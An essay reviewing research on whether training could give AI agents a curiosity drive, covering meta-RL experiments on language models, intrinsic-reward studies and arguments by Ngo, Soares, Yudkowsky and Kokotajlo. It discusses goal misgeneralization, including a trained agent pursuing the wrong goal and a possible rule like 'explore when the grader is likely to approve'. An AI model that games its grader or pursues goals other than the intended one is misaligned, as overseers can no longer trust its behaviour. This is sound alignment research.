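Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, built ten groups of text games that hide something from the player, including twenty questions, Wordle, battleship and a murder mystery. They had Llama 3.1 8B, another model from Meta, play most of the training games 20 times each with its randomness turned up. They then trained it to imitate its quickest wins and to prefer them to failed or slower attempts. Averaged over the ten groups, its success rate rose by 47 per cent of the original level. They also tested whether the skill carried over by leaving one group at a time out of training.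 Training without the bandit games still raised the model's success at identifying the best lever after 20 pulls from 42 to 62 per cent. Training on the other groups barely helped with Mastermind, a code-breaking game.

"Curious" has a narrow meaning in that title. Tajwar and colleagues say they want the agent to gather only the information its task requires, rather than seek out everything knowable. Their training treats the quickest win as the best, so every question that doesn't help makes an attempt look worse. This teaches the model when to stop asking as well as when to ask.

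Others reward a model across repeated attempts at the same task, as RL² does. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, up to three attempts at each task and had it write a reflection after each failure. An attempt earned credit for success in later attempts, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. A second copy of the model had the same number of attempts in each training step, but each attempt was independent.

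| Task | Reward across attempts: first try | Within three tries | Each attempt alone: first try | Within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 44% | 74% | 52% | 55% |
| Online shopping | 68% | 89% | 73% | 75% |
| Sokoban | 42% | 56% | 42% | 44% |

In Minesweeper and the shopping task, the model trained across attempts did worse at first and much better by the end, as we would expect if it was giving up early success to gain information. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the player can see the whole board, so there are no hidden facts to uncover and the model must have learned something else, such as how to recover from a bad plan. The model also did better than the other copy on two kinds of household task it hadn't practised, succeeding 81 per cent of the time against 58 on one, and 50 against 36 on the other.

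"Induces" may be too strong a word. The model varied its play most before any of this training. Ordinary reinforcement learning removed much of that variety, and training across attempts preserved more of it. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from doing less damage to a habit the model already had.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of transfer. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack, and tested it on mazes and Mastermind, which it had never practised. The reward was the number of wins in three attempts. By the third attempt, the model solved 55 per cent of the mazes and 59 per cent of the Mastermind codes. A copy trained on the same games with a reward for each attempt solved 45 and 21 per cent, and the original model solved 22 and 27 per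 cent. A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Lin and colleagues also counted how many new places a model visited on its second attempt after failing the first. The original model visited 1.6 on average, the copy rewarded for each attempt separately visited 4.1, and the copy rewarded across attempts visited 4.7. Most of the extra exploring came from ordinary task reward, perhaps because getting through a maze already requires some looking around within a single attempt. Exploration increases reward only if a discovery is still useful at some later point that the reward covers, and that point can come within the same attempt.

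*MAGE* (2026) uses a similar approach for games against opponents but bases the reward on the last episode of the sequence. Exploring in earlier episodes therefore doesn't lower the agent's reward, which removes the sacrifice that left RL² stuck.

### When task training reduces exploration

But task training can also reduce exploration. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put language models into text worlds without a task and told them to explore freely for up to 100 steps. They measured what share of a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions each model discovered in each world. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent before task training and 18.8 per cent afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent. In a simulated science world, Qwen2.5-7B explored for 63 steps on average before training, but stopped after about 7 once trained. The same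 training raised its average success on tasks from 25 to 68 per cent.

If these models had a general drive to seek novelty, they should have kept exploring when they had no other task. But such a drive would have been of little use in training, which rewarded single attempts at tasks from the same families of worlds. A model could therefore learn much of what it needed in advance and store it in its weights.

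Task reward alone didn't lead the models to explore more, although exploring would have helped them a little. Ye and colleagues trained other copies that alternated between tasks and free exploration, with a direct reward for the share of the list they discovered. These copies succeeded on 71 and 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 68 and 74 per cent for the copies trained only on tasks. When the task-only model failed, it often repeated an invalid action, and it used only 1 per cent of its moves to seek information, compared with 7.5 per cent for the model that also trained on exploration.

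Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model from Anthropic, discovered 89.5 per cent of the items on the lists when told to explore. This shows how well a strong model can explore on request, but we can't determine from Ye and colleagues' test which part of its training taught it to. We also can't infer from a coverage score or a success rate whether a model values information for its own sake.

Language agents may have some skill at exploring before reinforcement learning begins. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on these agents mostly refines behaviour that the original model already supports. A small experiment in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) is consistent with this. Before training, a model that looked up documents to answer questions tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches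 per problem. Training with reward only for correct answers increased the number of problems it could solve by four, and adding a curiosity bonus produced a smaller gain. The run with the bonus stopped early because of a hardware conflict, so the comparison is only weak evidence. But if these models mostly choose among ways of exploring that they already know, they have less to learn from reward than Ngo's argument assumes.

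### When is curiosity any use?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, set out general conditions for curiosity in a comment on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. The environment must be unpredictable enough that evolution or training can't supply the answers in advance, but not so unpredictable that nothing the agent learns is useful. The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward. Plants, which can't do this, are never curious. The agent also needs a memory and a long enough life for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort, which would explain why young animals are more curious than old ones. Branwen expects curiosity to stop emerging if any one of these conditions is missing.

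How many of these conditions hold for a language model depends on its job. A model answering a question from a document in front of it has nothing to explore, but for a coding agent that will work for hours in an unfamiliar codebase, ten minutes of reading can easily save more time than it takes. Today's models can also act on what they learn, though results from the game Mastermind suggest they do so poorly without practice. Lin and colleagues' training more than doubled the success rate. Memory is a practical limit. Their model could hold about 32,000 tokens, which restricted each game to three attempts. An agent that loses its record when a session ends can't use what it discovered later, unless its developers give it somewhere to keep notes.

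Branwen also argued that machines can avoid much of the exploring that animals have to do. A kitten plays because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, but a robot cat can start with a copy of a trained cat's network, so it has no need to play. Developers can pool the experience of a fleet of robots, train them in simulation, or use records of what people have already tried. They could also give each robot a different theory about the world, have it act on that theory until it succeeds or fails, and train the next network on the results. The fleet as a whole would explore efficiently, even though each robot would stick rigidly to its own theory.

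Language models already learn from an enormous record of human trial and error, and every copy of a model has the same weights. A coding agent therefore doesn't need to experiment to find out how a common programming language works. But it can't learn from this shared experience why one company's database rejects a particular date, or which of two settings files the program reads. It has to investigate, and training tasks that depend on such local facts are the most likely to reward it for exploring.

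## Does exploring well require a curiosity drive?

An engineer can find it tedious to hunt for a bug in an unfamiliar database and still do it well. Soares makes a similar point about AI in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He expects a capable AI to notice things that surprise it and investigate until it can explain them. Humans do this largely because they are curious, but he sees no reason why an AI must be. He compares curiosity with the survival instinct. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee will keep out of the road without fearing death, because it can't fetch coffee after a truck has hit it.

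Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection on the If Anyone Builds It website. They argue that people who insist AI will be curious are considering only two kinds of mind, one that delights in discovery and one that never investigates anything. An agent could instead estimate the value of information and investigate whenever that value outweighs the time and resources needed to get it. In the two-door example, it would peek only while the prize was still there.

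### The odd patch of dirt

It is harder to see how an agent could calculate the value of knowledge whose use nobody can foresee. Suppose you notice an oddly coloured patch of dirt. You have no reason to think it matters, so you can't list the possible answers and work out what each would be worth. A curious person might dig anyway and find buried treasure.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that human curiosity is less indiscriminate than this story suggests. People are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious when they wake up and find their hand still attached to their wrist. Evolution tuned these reactions to the kinds of thing that tended to be worth investigating. An AI could study the same record of what was worth investigating, form the general concept of information that proves useful for non-obvious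 reasons, and estimate how often each kind of oddity leads to such information. It might then investigate every squawk, but patches of dirt only when that takes little effort, and adjust this policy with experience.

If one odd patch of soil in a thousand hides something worth 500, looking is worth 0.5 on average, even though the agent can't name anything it might find. It should scrape the soil aside if that takes effort worth 0.1, and walk on if it would have to hire a digger for 5. Choosing the right category is difficult because the patch counts as discoloured soil, as a sign of recent digging and as something unusual near a house, and each category may have a different success rate. An agent with little experience has few cases to count and no obvious way to choose between the categories. A built-in curiosity about certain things would supply a rough answer before the agent had enough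 evidence to work one out.

That rough answer can also be poor. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long satisfied with the explanation that lightning comes from an angry Thor, while many students are bored by the far more useful mathematics of how lightning really works. Evolution has not had time to adapt our sense of wonder to modern science. They add that a chess player who is sentimental about pawns will probably play worse than one who protects them only when that helps to win.

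In a comment on Soares's essay, Gwern Branwen argues that agents could learn this detached skill by training in many varied simulations. Such an agent might look curious because it investigates whenever doing so helps with its task. But it would not value information for its own sake, and would pass up some investigations that an animal might make.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires of its own about gathering information. They also allow that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. They are more confident that such instincts would differ from human curiosity. They therefore grant much of what Ngo needs, since his argument doesn't require an AI's curiosity to resemble ours. They and Ngo still disagree about how likely training is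 to produce the drive, and whether a very capable AI would later replace it with a calculation.

### How boredom became an end for humans

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) discusses a closely related case, treating boredom as a trait that evolved because it made humans stop repeating themselves and try something else. Yudkowsky argues that humans came to want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use birth control.

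Yudkowsky suggests that the novelty people want is a steady supply of activities that teach them something new. Playing one level of a video game forever would be unbearable, even if the colours changed slightly each time, yet people don't tire of breathing or of the laws of physics staying the same. One reader objected that many people happily play Mario Kart thousands of times, so his account may describe some people better than others.

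He contrasts humans with an ideal optimiser that wants only paperclips. At first, it would put a lot of resources into finding better ways to make them, while using the best known method. As research brought smaller improvements, it would do less of it, and eventually it would make paperclips the same way over and over without minding the repetition. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example of an AI that wants tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible kind. Once it expected almost no improvement from further trials, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. Likewise, the agent with two levers tests the unknown one and then keeps pulling the better of the two.

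An agent that valued novelty for its own sake would keep trying new cheesecakes after that point and end up eating worse ones. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent can need to explore without having a reason to value exploring. But his account also includes a case of a means becoming an end, since natural selection favoured only reproduction and yet produced creatures who want novelty. If an ideal optimiser explores better than a human who gets bored, we need to explain why humans evolved to feel boredom.

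### What a limited agent gains from a drive

Evolution may have produced a curiosity drive because brains couldn't calculate when to explore. A commenter on Soares's essay similarly argued that powerful AIs will have curiosity drives by default. The commenter granted that a superintelligent planner could work out when to explore, but asked how an AI would become that capable. A curiosity drive gives a weaker agent something to learn from even when no task provides a reward.

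Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, call the general problem of finding the best exploration policy intractable. Even an agent with only four possible moves and two possible observations after each has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible futures to consider when it looks five steps ahead, and about 10¹⁸ when it looks twenty steps ahead. They describe a robot that has to map something such as air pollution across a region, and must balance the accuracy of the map against how much it travels and measures. In practice, such a robot has to take shortcuts, such as heading for the most informative spot without considering how hard it is to reach.

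A drive can serve as this kind of shortcut. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which drives an evolutionary process would give to a learner with particular limitations. They defined the optimal reward function as

r* = arg max over r of E over e [E over h of F(h)].

Here e is an environment drawn from the range the agent might be born into. The history h is everything that happens to the agent in that environment as it learns from the internal reward r, and F(h) is the agent's fitness, for example the total amount it eats. The definition involves two nested searches. Evolution searches across many lives for a good r, and during each life the agent searches for behaviour that earns r.

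Fitness is one of the candidates for r, so the best r can't do worse than fitness. It does better when some limitation prevents the agent from working out how to achieve fitness directly. An internal reward for something else, such as seeing new places, can then lead the agent to behaviour it would not have found by aiming at food.

Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid that has three corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it. After the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans far ahead, but its predictions depend only on its current observation. It therefore can't take into account which corridors it has just searched, and it expects food wherever it has found food before.

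The researchers gave the bird a reward with two parts, one for having just eaten and one for novelty. The novelty part was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last made the same move from the same place. Repeating a move immediately earns 0, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. The researchers then searched for the best weights for the two parts. On average across 200 simulated environments, birds rewarded only for eating caught 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps, birds that moved at random caught 60.5, and birds with the best weights caught 408.7.

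That mixture weights novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, so a move the bird hasn't made for ten steps earns it about six times as much reward as having just eaten. The bird plans explicitly to obtain this reward, which makes novelty one of its terminal goals and not just a signal that shaped its habits. Of these birds, one that mostly wants novelty eats the most worms. The experiment shows how much a limited planner can gain from a curiosity drive, but not how easily a wider search would find one, because Singh and colleagues chose the two ingredients themselves, expecting novelty to help.

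Another of their experiments used a less obvious kind of curiosity. An agent lived in a six-by-six grid with two boxes in the corners. It had to open a closed box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized hunger slightly less while a box was opening, with a reward of −0.01 instead of −0.05. Agents with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives opening the boxes, so they were already good at it when food appeared. A useful drive can be harmful if it is too strong, however. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

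Agents rewarded only for eating could also explore, even though they didn't value boxes or novelty. The best reward of this type penalized the agent 0.01 for every step it was hungry. The agent's estimates for untried actions started near zero, while its estimates for familiar actions fell as the penalties accumulated. Untried actions therefore looked better until the agent tried them and its estimates for them fell too. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that an agent can get the benefits of curiosity in many ways, though this method is neither a curiosity drive nor a calculation of the value of information.

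### The advantage disappears in a stronger agent

How much a drive helps depends on how limited the agent is. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan, in a version where it could see the worm. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward, so a novelty drive couldn't help. With eight steps or more, it could always plan a route to the worm, and the drive again added nothing. At depths in between, the drive helped a great deal. In some cases, a bird with the drive did at least as well as a bird that lacked it but could plan two steps further ahead.

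In the version where the bird couldn't see the worm, another agent kept track of where the worm might be and planned its moves by considering how each visit would change its beliefs. In effect, it calculated the value of information. It caught 0.115 worms per step. The bird with the best curiosity drive caught 0.075, about 65 per cent as many, and one that moved at random caught 0.006.

These results fit both the objection and the reply. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate internal reward. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from Samuelson and Swinkels in *Theoretical Economics*, that if people fully understood how the world works, a desire for as many descendants as possible would do more for their reproductive success than desires for food and sex. Without that understanding, it helps for people to want intermediate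 things such as food and sex. Soares's argument is strongest for a superintelligence, whereas a half-trained policy is closer to the bird that can plan only a few steps ahead.

The best internal reward for a limited agent doesn't always include a strong attraction to the unfamiliar. Sorg and colleagues built another world, which had a dark room where the bird couldn't tell which of two positions it was in. A bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and out of the room on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function gave a small bonus (weight 0.047) for actions the bird had rarely tried and a heavy penalty (weight −0.963) for situations where its predictions kept failing. A bird with this reward function learned to walk around the room and caught 0.090 worms per step, compared with 0.014 for the bird rewarded only for eating.

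A reward for surprise would have drawn the bird towards the room. Since the bird's model couldn't improve there, it did better by avoiding the room once it had learned enough about the rest of the world. The same mixture also worked well in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird earned 0.078 worms per step there, almost as many as the 0.081 it earned with the best reward for that world. So one general attitude to the unknown can help in more than one environment, at least when the agent has a similar weakness in each.

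### Which kinds of curiosity help?

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compares a broader range of possible drives in simulated agents. Each agent sought one of six things: novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, surprise combined with varied behaviour, or places that are hard to reach from elsewhere. The agents explored mazes of 100 locations, some of which formed rooms with special properties. The researchers measured how quickly each agent found every location, how accurately it learned where its actions led, and how evenly it spread its visits.

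| Feature of the maze | Drives that helped | Drives that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| A room that is easy to enter and hard to leave | Novelty, for finding new places | Surprise and information gain |
| A room with exits to many distant places | Surprise and information gain, for learning the map | Novelty |
| A room where actions have random results | Novelty, for spreading visits evenly | Surprise |
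| Many parallel branches | Information gain | Novelty |

An information-seeking agent tries every action, including those that return it to the room it has just escaped. A novelty-seeking agent heads for places it has rarely seen, but may overlook a branch because it hasn't learned that an untried action leads there. Surprise-seeking agents stayed in the random room long after they had learned what they could, like the agent in front of the noisy television.

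Across another 135 types of maze, information gain was generally best for discovering locations and learning the map, and novelty was best for visiting places evenly. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three measures. Within each type of maze, Gruaz and colleagues scored the drives from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The mixture sometimes scored below 0, meaning it beat every drive used alone. These scores are relative, so they don't show how many steps a better drive would save.

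The empowerment agent did badly throughout. It can't predict what its actions will do in a place it has never visited, so it expects to have little control there and stays where it is. When the researchers gave it an accurate map from the start, it spent most of its time in the room with the most exits. Ngo lists curiosity and empowerment together as goals that training might produce, but an agent that seeks control may avoid the unfamiliar places that a curious agent would explore.

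The usual reason to explore is to find something of value, so Gruaz and colleagues also put a reward in the mazes. Information gain worked best when the reward was there from the beginning, and also when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned where it was. When the reward appeared late and unannounced, novelty was the better drive, because agents that sought novelty kept returning to every part of the maze. A 3:1 mixture of information gain and novelty did nearly as well as the best drive in each of the three cases.

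This is good evidence that a fairly simple curiosity drive can be useful in many environments, as Ngo's argument requires. It is weaker evidence that agents need such a drive, because Gruaz and colleagues compared the drives only with each other and with random behaviour. They did not test an agent that explored based on how likely it thought it was to find a reward. Their agents also had perfect memory and learned efficiently, and a drive might help most when an agent lacks both advantages.

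*Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2022) treats curiosity as a separate goal that competes with reward. The agent compares the last reward R with the value E of the last thing it learned. It pursues reward if R ≥ E − η, and information otherwise. The threshold η represents boredom, and a higher value makes the agent stop exploring sooner. Suppose η is 0.1 and the last reward was 0.3. An observation worth 0.5 keeps the agent exploring, because 0.3 is less than 0.5 − 0.1. If the next observation is worth only 0.2, the agent switches to pursuing reward.

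This agent collected as much reward as standard methods on several lever tasks and sometimes more, although it never explored for the sake of reward. Its advantage was usually small, but it was much larger on a task where the rewards were misleading at first and the other methods did little better than chance. Peterson and Verstynen conclude that curiosity is a sufficient motive for all exploration. A handful of simulations can't support a claim that strong, and somebody still has to decide how much reward a given amount of learning is worth before the rule can be used. Still, the results suggest that an agent can value knowledge as an end without losing much reward. If the loss is small during training, training on reward will put little pressure on the agent to lose the drive.

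### Can a learning process find a curiosity drive?

In their early experiments, Singh and his colleagues found good reward functions by testing many candidates, which is too slow when there are many possibilities. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a method that instead improves the reward function in small steps during the agent's life. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) continued this line of work and repeated its premise that every practical agent has limits that a good internal reward can help overcome.

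Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the idea to whole lifetimes. One task was a set of empty rooms with an invisible goal, which stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and then moved for the next. Each lifetime began with a new agent with a random policy. The agent learned only from an internal reward, which a neural network calculated from everything that had happened in the agent's life so far. Zheng and colleagues adjusted this network to increase the total task reward over the agent's life.

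With the best internal reward for this task, the agent would visit new places until it found the goal, then go straight back to the goal in every later episode. Zheng and colleagues report that a reward for seeking information emerged when it was useful for the task, although nobody had written a novelty formula into the network. This supports the idea that optimising for task reward alone can produce something like curiosity. Such a reward also signals when to stop looking, so it is closer to well-judged exploration than to a permanent appetite for new places.

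In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for short computer programs instead of network weights. Each program had up to seven building blocks and calculated a reward from the agent's experience. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained an agent on that reward. They kept the programs whose agents earned the most task reward over their lifetimes. They tried candidates in easy environments first and devoted their computing power to the promising ones.

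Their two best programs were new, to their knowledge, and performed as well as or better than published curiosity methods designed by people. The programs worked in settings as different as navigating a grid, landing a spacecraft and controlling a simulated four-legged robot. Agents in these settings receive different kinds of observation, so a successful program has to capture something general about exploring.

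One published method that can be written in this programming language shows how simple a measure of novelty can be. It uses two neural networks that receive the same observation. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its output. The copy becomes accurate for familiar observations and remains poor for unfamiliar ones, so the difference between the two outputs can serve as a reward for novelty. This supports the third step of the argument, that a general liking for novelty is easy for a network to represent. But a seven-block program can be more complex than its length suggests, because a single block can be an entire neural network. Alet and colleagues also took their blocks from existing curiosity methods, which made such programs easier to find.

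### Searching for a reward is different from training a policy

The reply based on limited agents has a serious gap. In all these experiments, an outer process searches over reward functions, and the agent then learns from the one it is given. The agents in Ngo's argument are trained without this outer process. Engineers fix the task reward, and training adjusts a single policy.

We can see the difference in the mathematics. Zheng and colleagues change the parameters η of the internal reward in proportion to

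G · ∇_θ log π(a | s) · ∇_η θ,

where G is the task reward over the rest of the agent's life and θ stands for the weights of its policy. The final factor measures how a small change to the internal reward would have changed the policy that the agent learned. It gives credit to a reward function for the behaviour that it eventually teaches. The ordinary policy-gradient update has no such factor. It makes successful actions more likely, whether they come from a drive, a calculation or a fixed routine.

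The reward function is also the only place the outer search can store what it learns, because Zheng and colleagues discard the policy at the end of each lifetime. Evolution has a similar restriction, since animals can't inherit what their parents learned. AI developers can keep the weights. A bird with a memory, trained for long enough in the three corridors, could learn the routine "after eating, check the other two corridors in turn". It would find the worms efficiently without wanting novelty, and nothing in training would favor replacing the routine with a drive.

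Agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning come closer to the two nested searches. Their weights are like genes, and the time an agent spends adapting to one task is like a lifetime. If the network adapts by scoring possible actions and favouring those with high scores, training could shape the scoring so that novelty raises an action's score. But training could equally produce a network that estimates the value of information, or one that explores through noise in its estimates, as Rentschler and Roberts suspect theirs did.

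Variety in the training tasks may make a drive more likely, because the more the tasks differ, the less a network can rely on stored routines. A routine for exploring three corridors doesn't help in a computer's file system, but "look where you haven't looked" applies in both. Zheng and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowledge of what to seek and knowledge of how to behave. In their experiments, learned rewards remained useful when the researchers changed how actions worked or substituted a different kind of agent, whereas policies carried over from earlier training did not transfer well. However, varied training could still produce either a network that values novelty or one that calculates when novelty is useful, and the calculation transfers just as well if the network is capable of it.

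Research on animals raises a further difficulty. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals come to find things rewarding by associating them with food or other basic needs. Singh and colleagues explain why most psychologists rejected this as an account of curiosity. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will even cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is rewarding. Learned associations also weaken when the reward stops, but animals stay interested in exploring even if it isn't paired with food again. This evidence suggests that animals evolved to be curious, rather than becoming curious by learning that exploration leads to food.

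The idea of a learned curiosity drive is weaker if training an AI is more like an animal's learning during its life, since a liking for exploration should then fade once exploration stops being rewarded. If training is more like evolution, the animal evidence supports the idea. Singh and colleagues observed that, in their experiments, learning during a life picked up what was constant in one environment, while the search for a reward function picked up what was constant across all of them. Training across many tasks can also pick up what is constant across environments, but it works more like learning during a life, by directly strengthening successful behaviour. Even a liking that would fade with more training can last if training stops first, because the policy's weights no longer change.

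## Why would training settle on curiosity rather than the intended goal?

Suppose engineers train a coding agent to fix bugs the way its users want. An agent that valued only novelty would keep opening unfamiliar files and would have no reason to repair the bugs it found, so training would strengthen policies that did repair them. Since curiosity alone can't earn full reward, the realistic candidate is an agent with some version of the intended goal plus a liking for novelty.

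Reward does little to rule out such a mixture. Let T be the reward that a policy earns per task on average, and N the amount of novelty it meets, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that maximises T + wN gives novelty the weight w. By that standard, its policy is at least as good as the best policy for the task alone, which means

T_mixed + w · N_mixed ≥ T_best + w · N_best.

So the lost reward, T_best − T_mixed, is at most w · (N_mixed − N_best), which is at most w. With a weight of 0.02, the agent loses no more than 0.02 reward per task on average, and training can act only on that small difference.

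A small loss doesn't explain why training would add the novelty term. If the agent can already work out when information is useful, the term makes its policy longer to describe and slightly worse. Simplicity bias can favour the mixture only if the novelty term replaces something more complicated. It might replace the calculation of when to explore, or a part of the intended goal that is hard for the network to represent, such as users' views about how much exploration is too much.

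### How much reward is simplicity worth?

The formula L + N · D, which Marty and colleagues use for networks that classify images, shows how such a replacement could win for a while. Here L is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, N is the number of episodes, and D is the number of bits the rule's misfit adds per episode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "explore whatever is unfamiliar" takes 40 fewer bits to describe than a rule for judging when exploring is worthwhile, but fits the rewarded behaviour slightly worse, which adds 0.01 bits per episode. After 1,000 episodes the misfit has added 10 bits, so the simpler rule's total is still 30 bits lower. The totals are equal after 4,000 episodes (40/0.01), and from then on the more precise rule has the lower total. If the misfit added only 0.0001 bits per episode, the simpler rule would keep the lower total for 400,000 episodes.

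Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch rules when the formula predicts. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images contained up to three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that often matched the answer, and a watermark that predicted the answer very well once a network had memorised the many possible patterns. They estimated the description length of each rule from how quickly a network could learn it. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks with little data relied on colour, and those with more data relied on shape. But where watermarks were available, networks with a great deal of data relied on them instead of shape, which nobody had intended. Similarly, longer training might replace an agent's crude liking for novelty with something like "explore when the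 grader is likely to approve".

An agent in reinforcement learning has no list of right answers, only rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended this kind of reasoning to agents. They studied an idealised learner that considers all possible policies at once and gives less weight to those that lose more reward. For this learner, a simpler policy stays ahead of a better one as long as

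Δλ · log n > n · ΔG.

Here n is the number of episodes, ΔG is how much less reward the simpler policy earns per episode, and Δλ is the difference in complexity. A policy is simple in this sense if many slightly different settings of the network's weights perform about equally well.

They then trained networks to steer a mouse towards cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about two episodes out of five and could be anywhere in the others. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Performance improved suddenly at each change. The average complexity estimate over 25 networks was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Stopping training in the second stage would have produced a competent mouse with the wrong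 goal. By the formula, if heading for the corner lost only 0.01 per episode, a complexity gap of 200 would keep it ahead of going straight to the cheese for about 250,000 episodes.

This is good evidence that simplicity bias affects agents as well as classifiers, but it comes from one toy environment. Elliott and colleagues haven't shown that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a real network's weights, behaves like their idealised learner. Their theorem also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy from the same start. That assumption fails when information is hidden. If peeking behind one of the two doors reduces the reward by 1, the best policy peeks and earns 99, while a lucky blind guess earns 100. So the theorem doesn't cover tasks in which an agent has to give something up to learn.

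Elliott and colleagues speculate that acquiring resources or control may be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each of many environments. An idealised learner might then settle on such behaviour even if it received somewhat less reward. The same could be true of exploring. But a general way of calculating the value of information would also make separate policies unnecessary, so this isn't yet a reason to expect a drive instead of that calculation.

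### What would each goal cost to represent?

A network that already predicts what it will observe can detect surprising observations with little extra computation. A language model, for instance, calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a low probability for the actual one already marks it as unexpected. A drive requires more, because an agent that plans for novelty must anticipate where it will be surprised. It could do so by tracking how uncertain its own predictions are, but training would still have to connect that uncertainty to its choices.

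The intended goal seems harder to learn than curiosity. "Fix the bug the way the user wants" requires a concept of users and their wishes, and nothing in the agent's observations measures those wishes directly. The difficulty could be large for an agent trained from scratch on simulated games.

A modern language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want before reinforcement learning begins. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a survey of the goals that advanced AIs might develop, points out that today's AIs already understand the concept of human intentions. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to encode, since the network has already learned some of the structure they depend on. The intended goal may then only need to refer to a concept the network already has, which might take no more bits than referring to surprise.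 Kokotajlo cautions that an AI can understand human intentions without adopting them as goals.

A planner whose goal is the prize behind one of the two doors already has a reason to peek, so it needs nothing extra to explore sensibly. The claim that curiosity is easy to learn is therefore most plausible for an agent that predicts well, plans poorly and has no ready-made concept of what people want. A small network trained from scratch fits this description much better than a large language model does.

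### How a stored judgement could become a goal

Even an agent that can calculate the value of information may stop doing so. Before each task, a coding agent might reason that it wants to fix the bug and that reading the tests would help, so it should read them. If it reaches the same conclusion nearly every time, training could cache that conclusion, replacing the reasoning with a stored judgement that reading unfamiliar files is worthwhile.

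Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reasoning takes 200 tokens per task and favours reading the files 95 per cent of the time. Reading them when they are useless wastes 1,000 tokens. An agent with the stored judgement saves 200 tokens on every task and wastes an average of 50, for a net saving of 150. Training would favour this only if using more tokens lowered the agent's reward, for example because it had a time limit.

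*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an objective that explicitly penalises this kind of judgement. The agent maximises its expected reward minus β · I(A; S), where I(A; S) measures how much its choice of action depends on the situation and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, exploring helped on eight tasks out of ten, and exploring only on those eight added 0.02 to the average return. A policy that always explores has an I of zero because its choice doesn't depend on the situation. The selective policy has an I of 0.72 bits, so it scores higher only if β is below 0.02/0.72, or about 0.028. Ordinary training has no such term, but limits on time or computing power may have a similar effect.

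Kokotajlo describes how caching might produce a terminal goal in a language model. Pretraining enables the model to play many roles, and further training fixes one of them, such as a helpful assistant. Long practice on real tasks then teaches the model to acquire information because this helps it to be helpful. At first, the model reasons each time that more information would help. Since this reasoning takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, the model does it less and less, until it almost never does. At that point, in Kokotajlo's account, acquiring information has become a terminal goal.

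A stored judgement that reading is useful is a terminal goal only if it keeps guiding the agent's plans when the agent knows that the original reason no longer applies. A driver who checks the mirror before changing lanes doesn't work out the reason every time, but would stop if somebody painted over the glass. Training would probably keep the judgement tied to its reason if the agent often met tasks where reading was useless. If such tasks were rare, that tie would seldom affect reward, so training would do little to preserve it.

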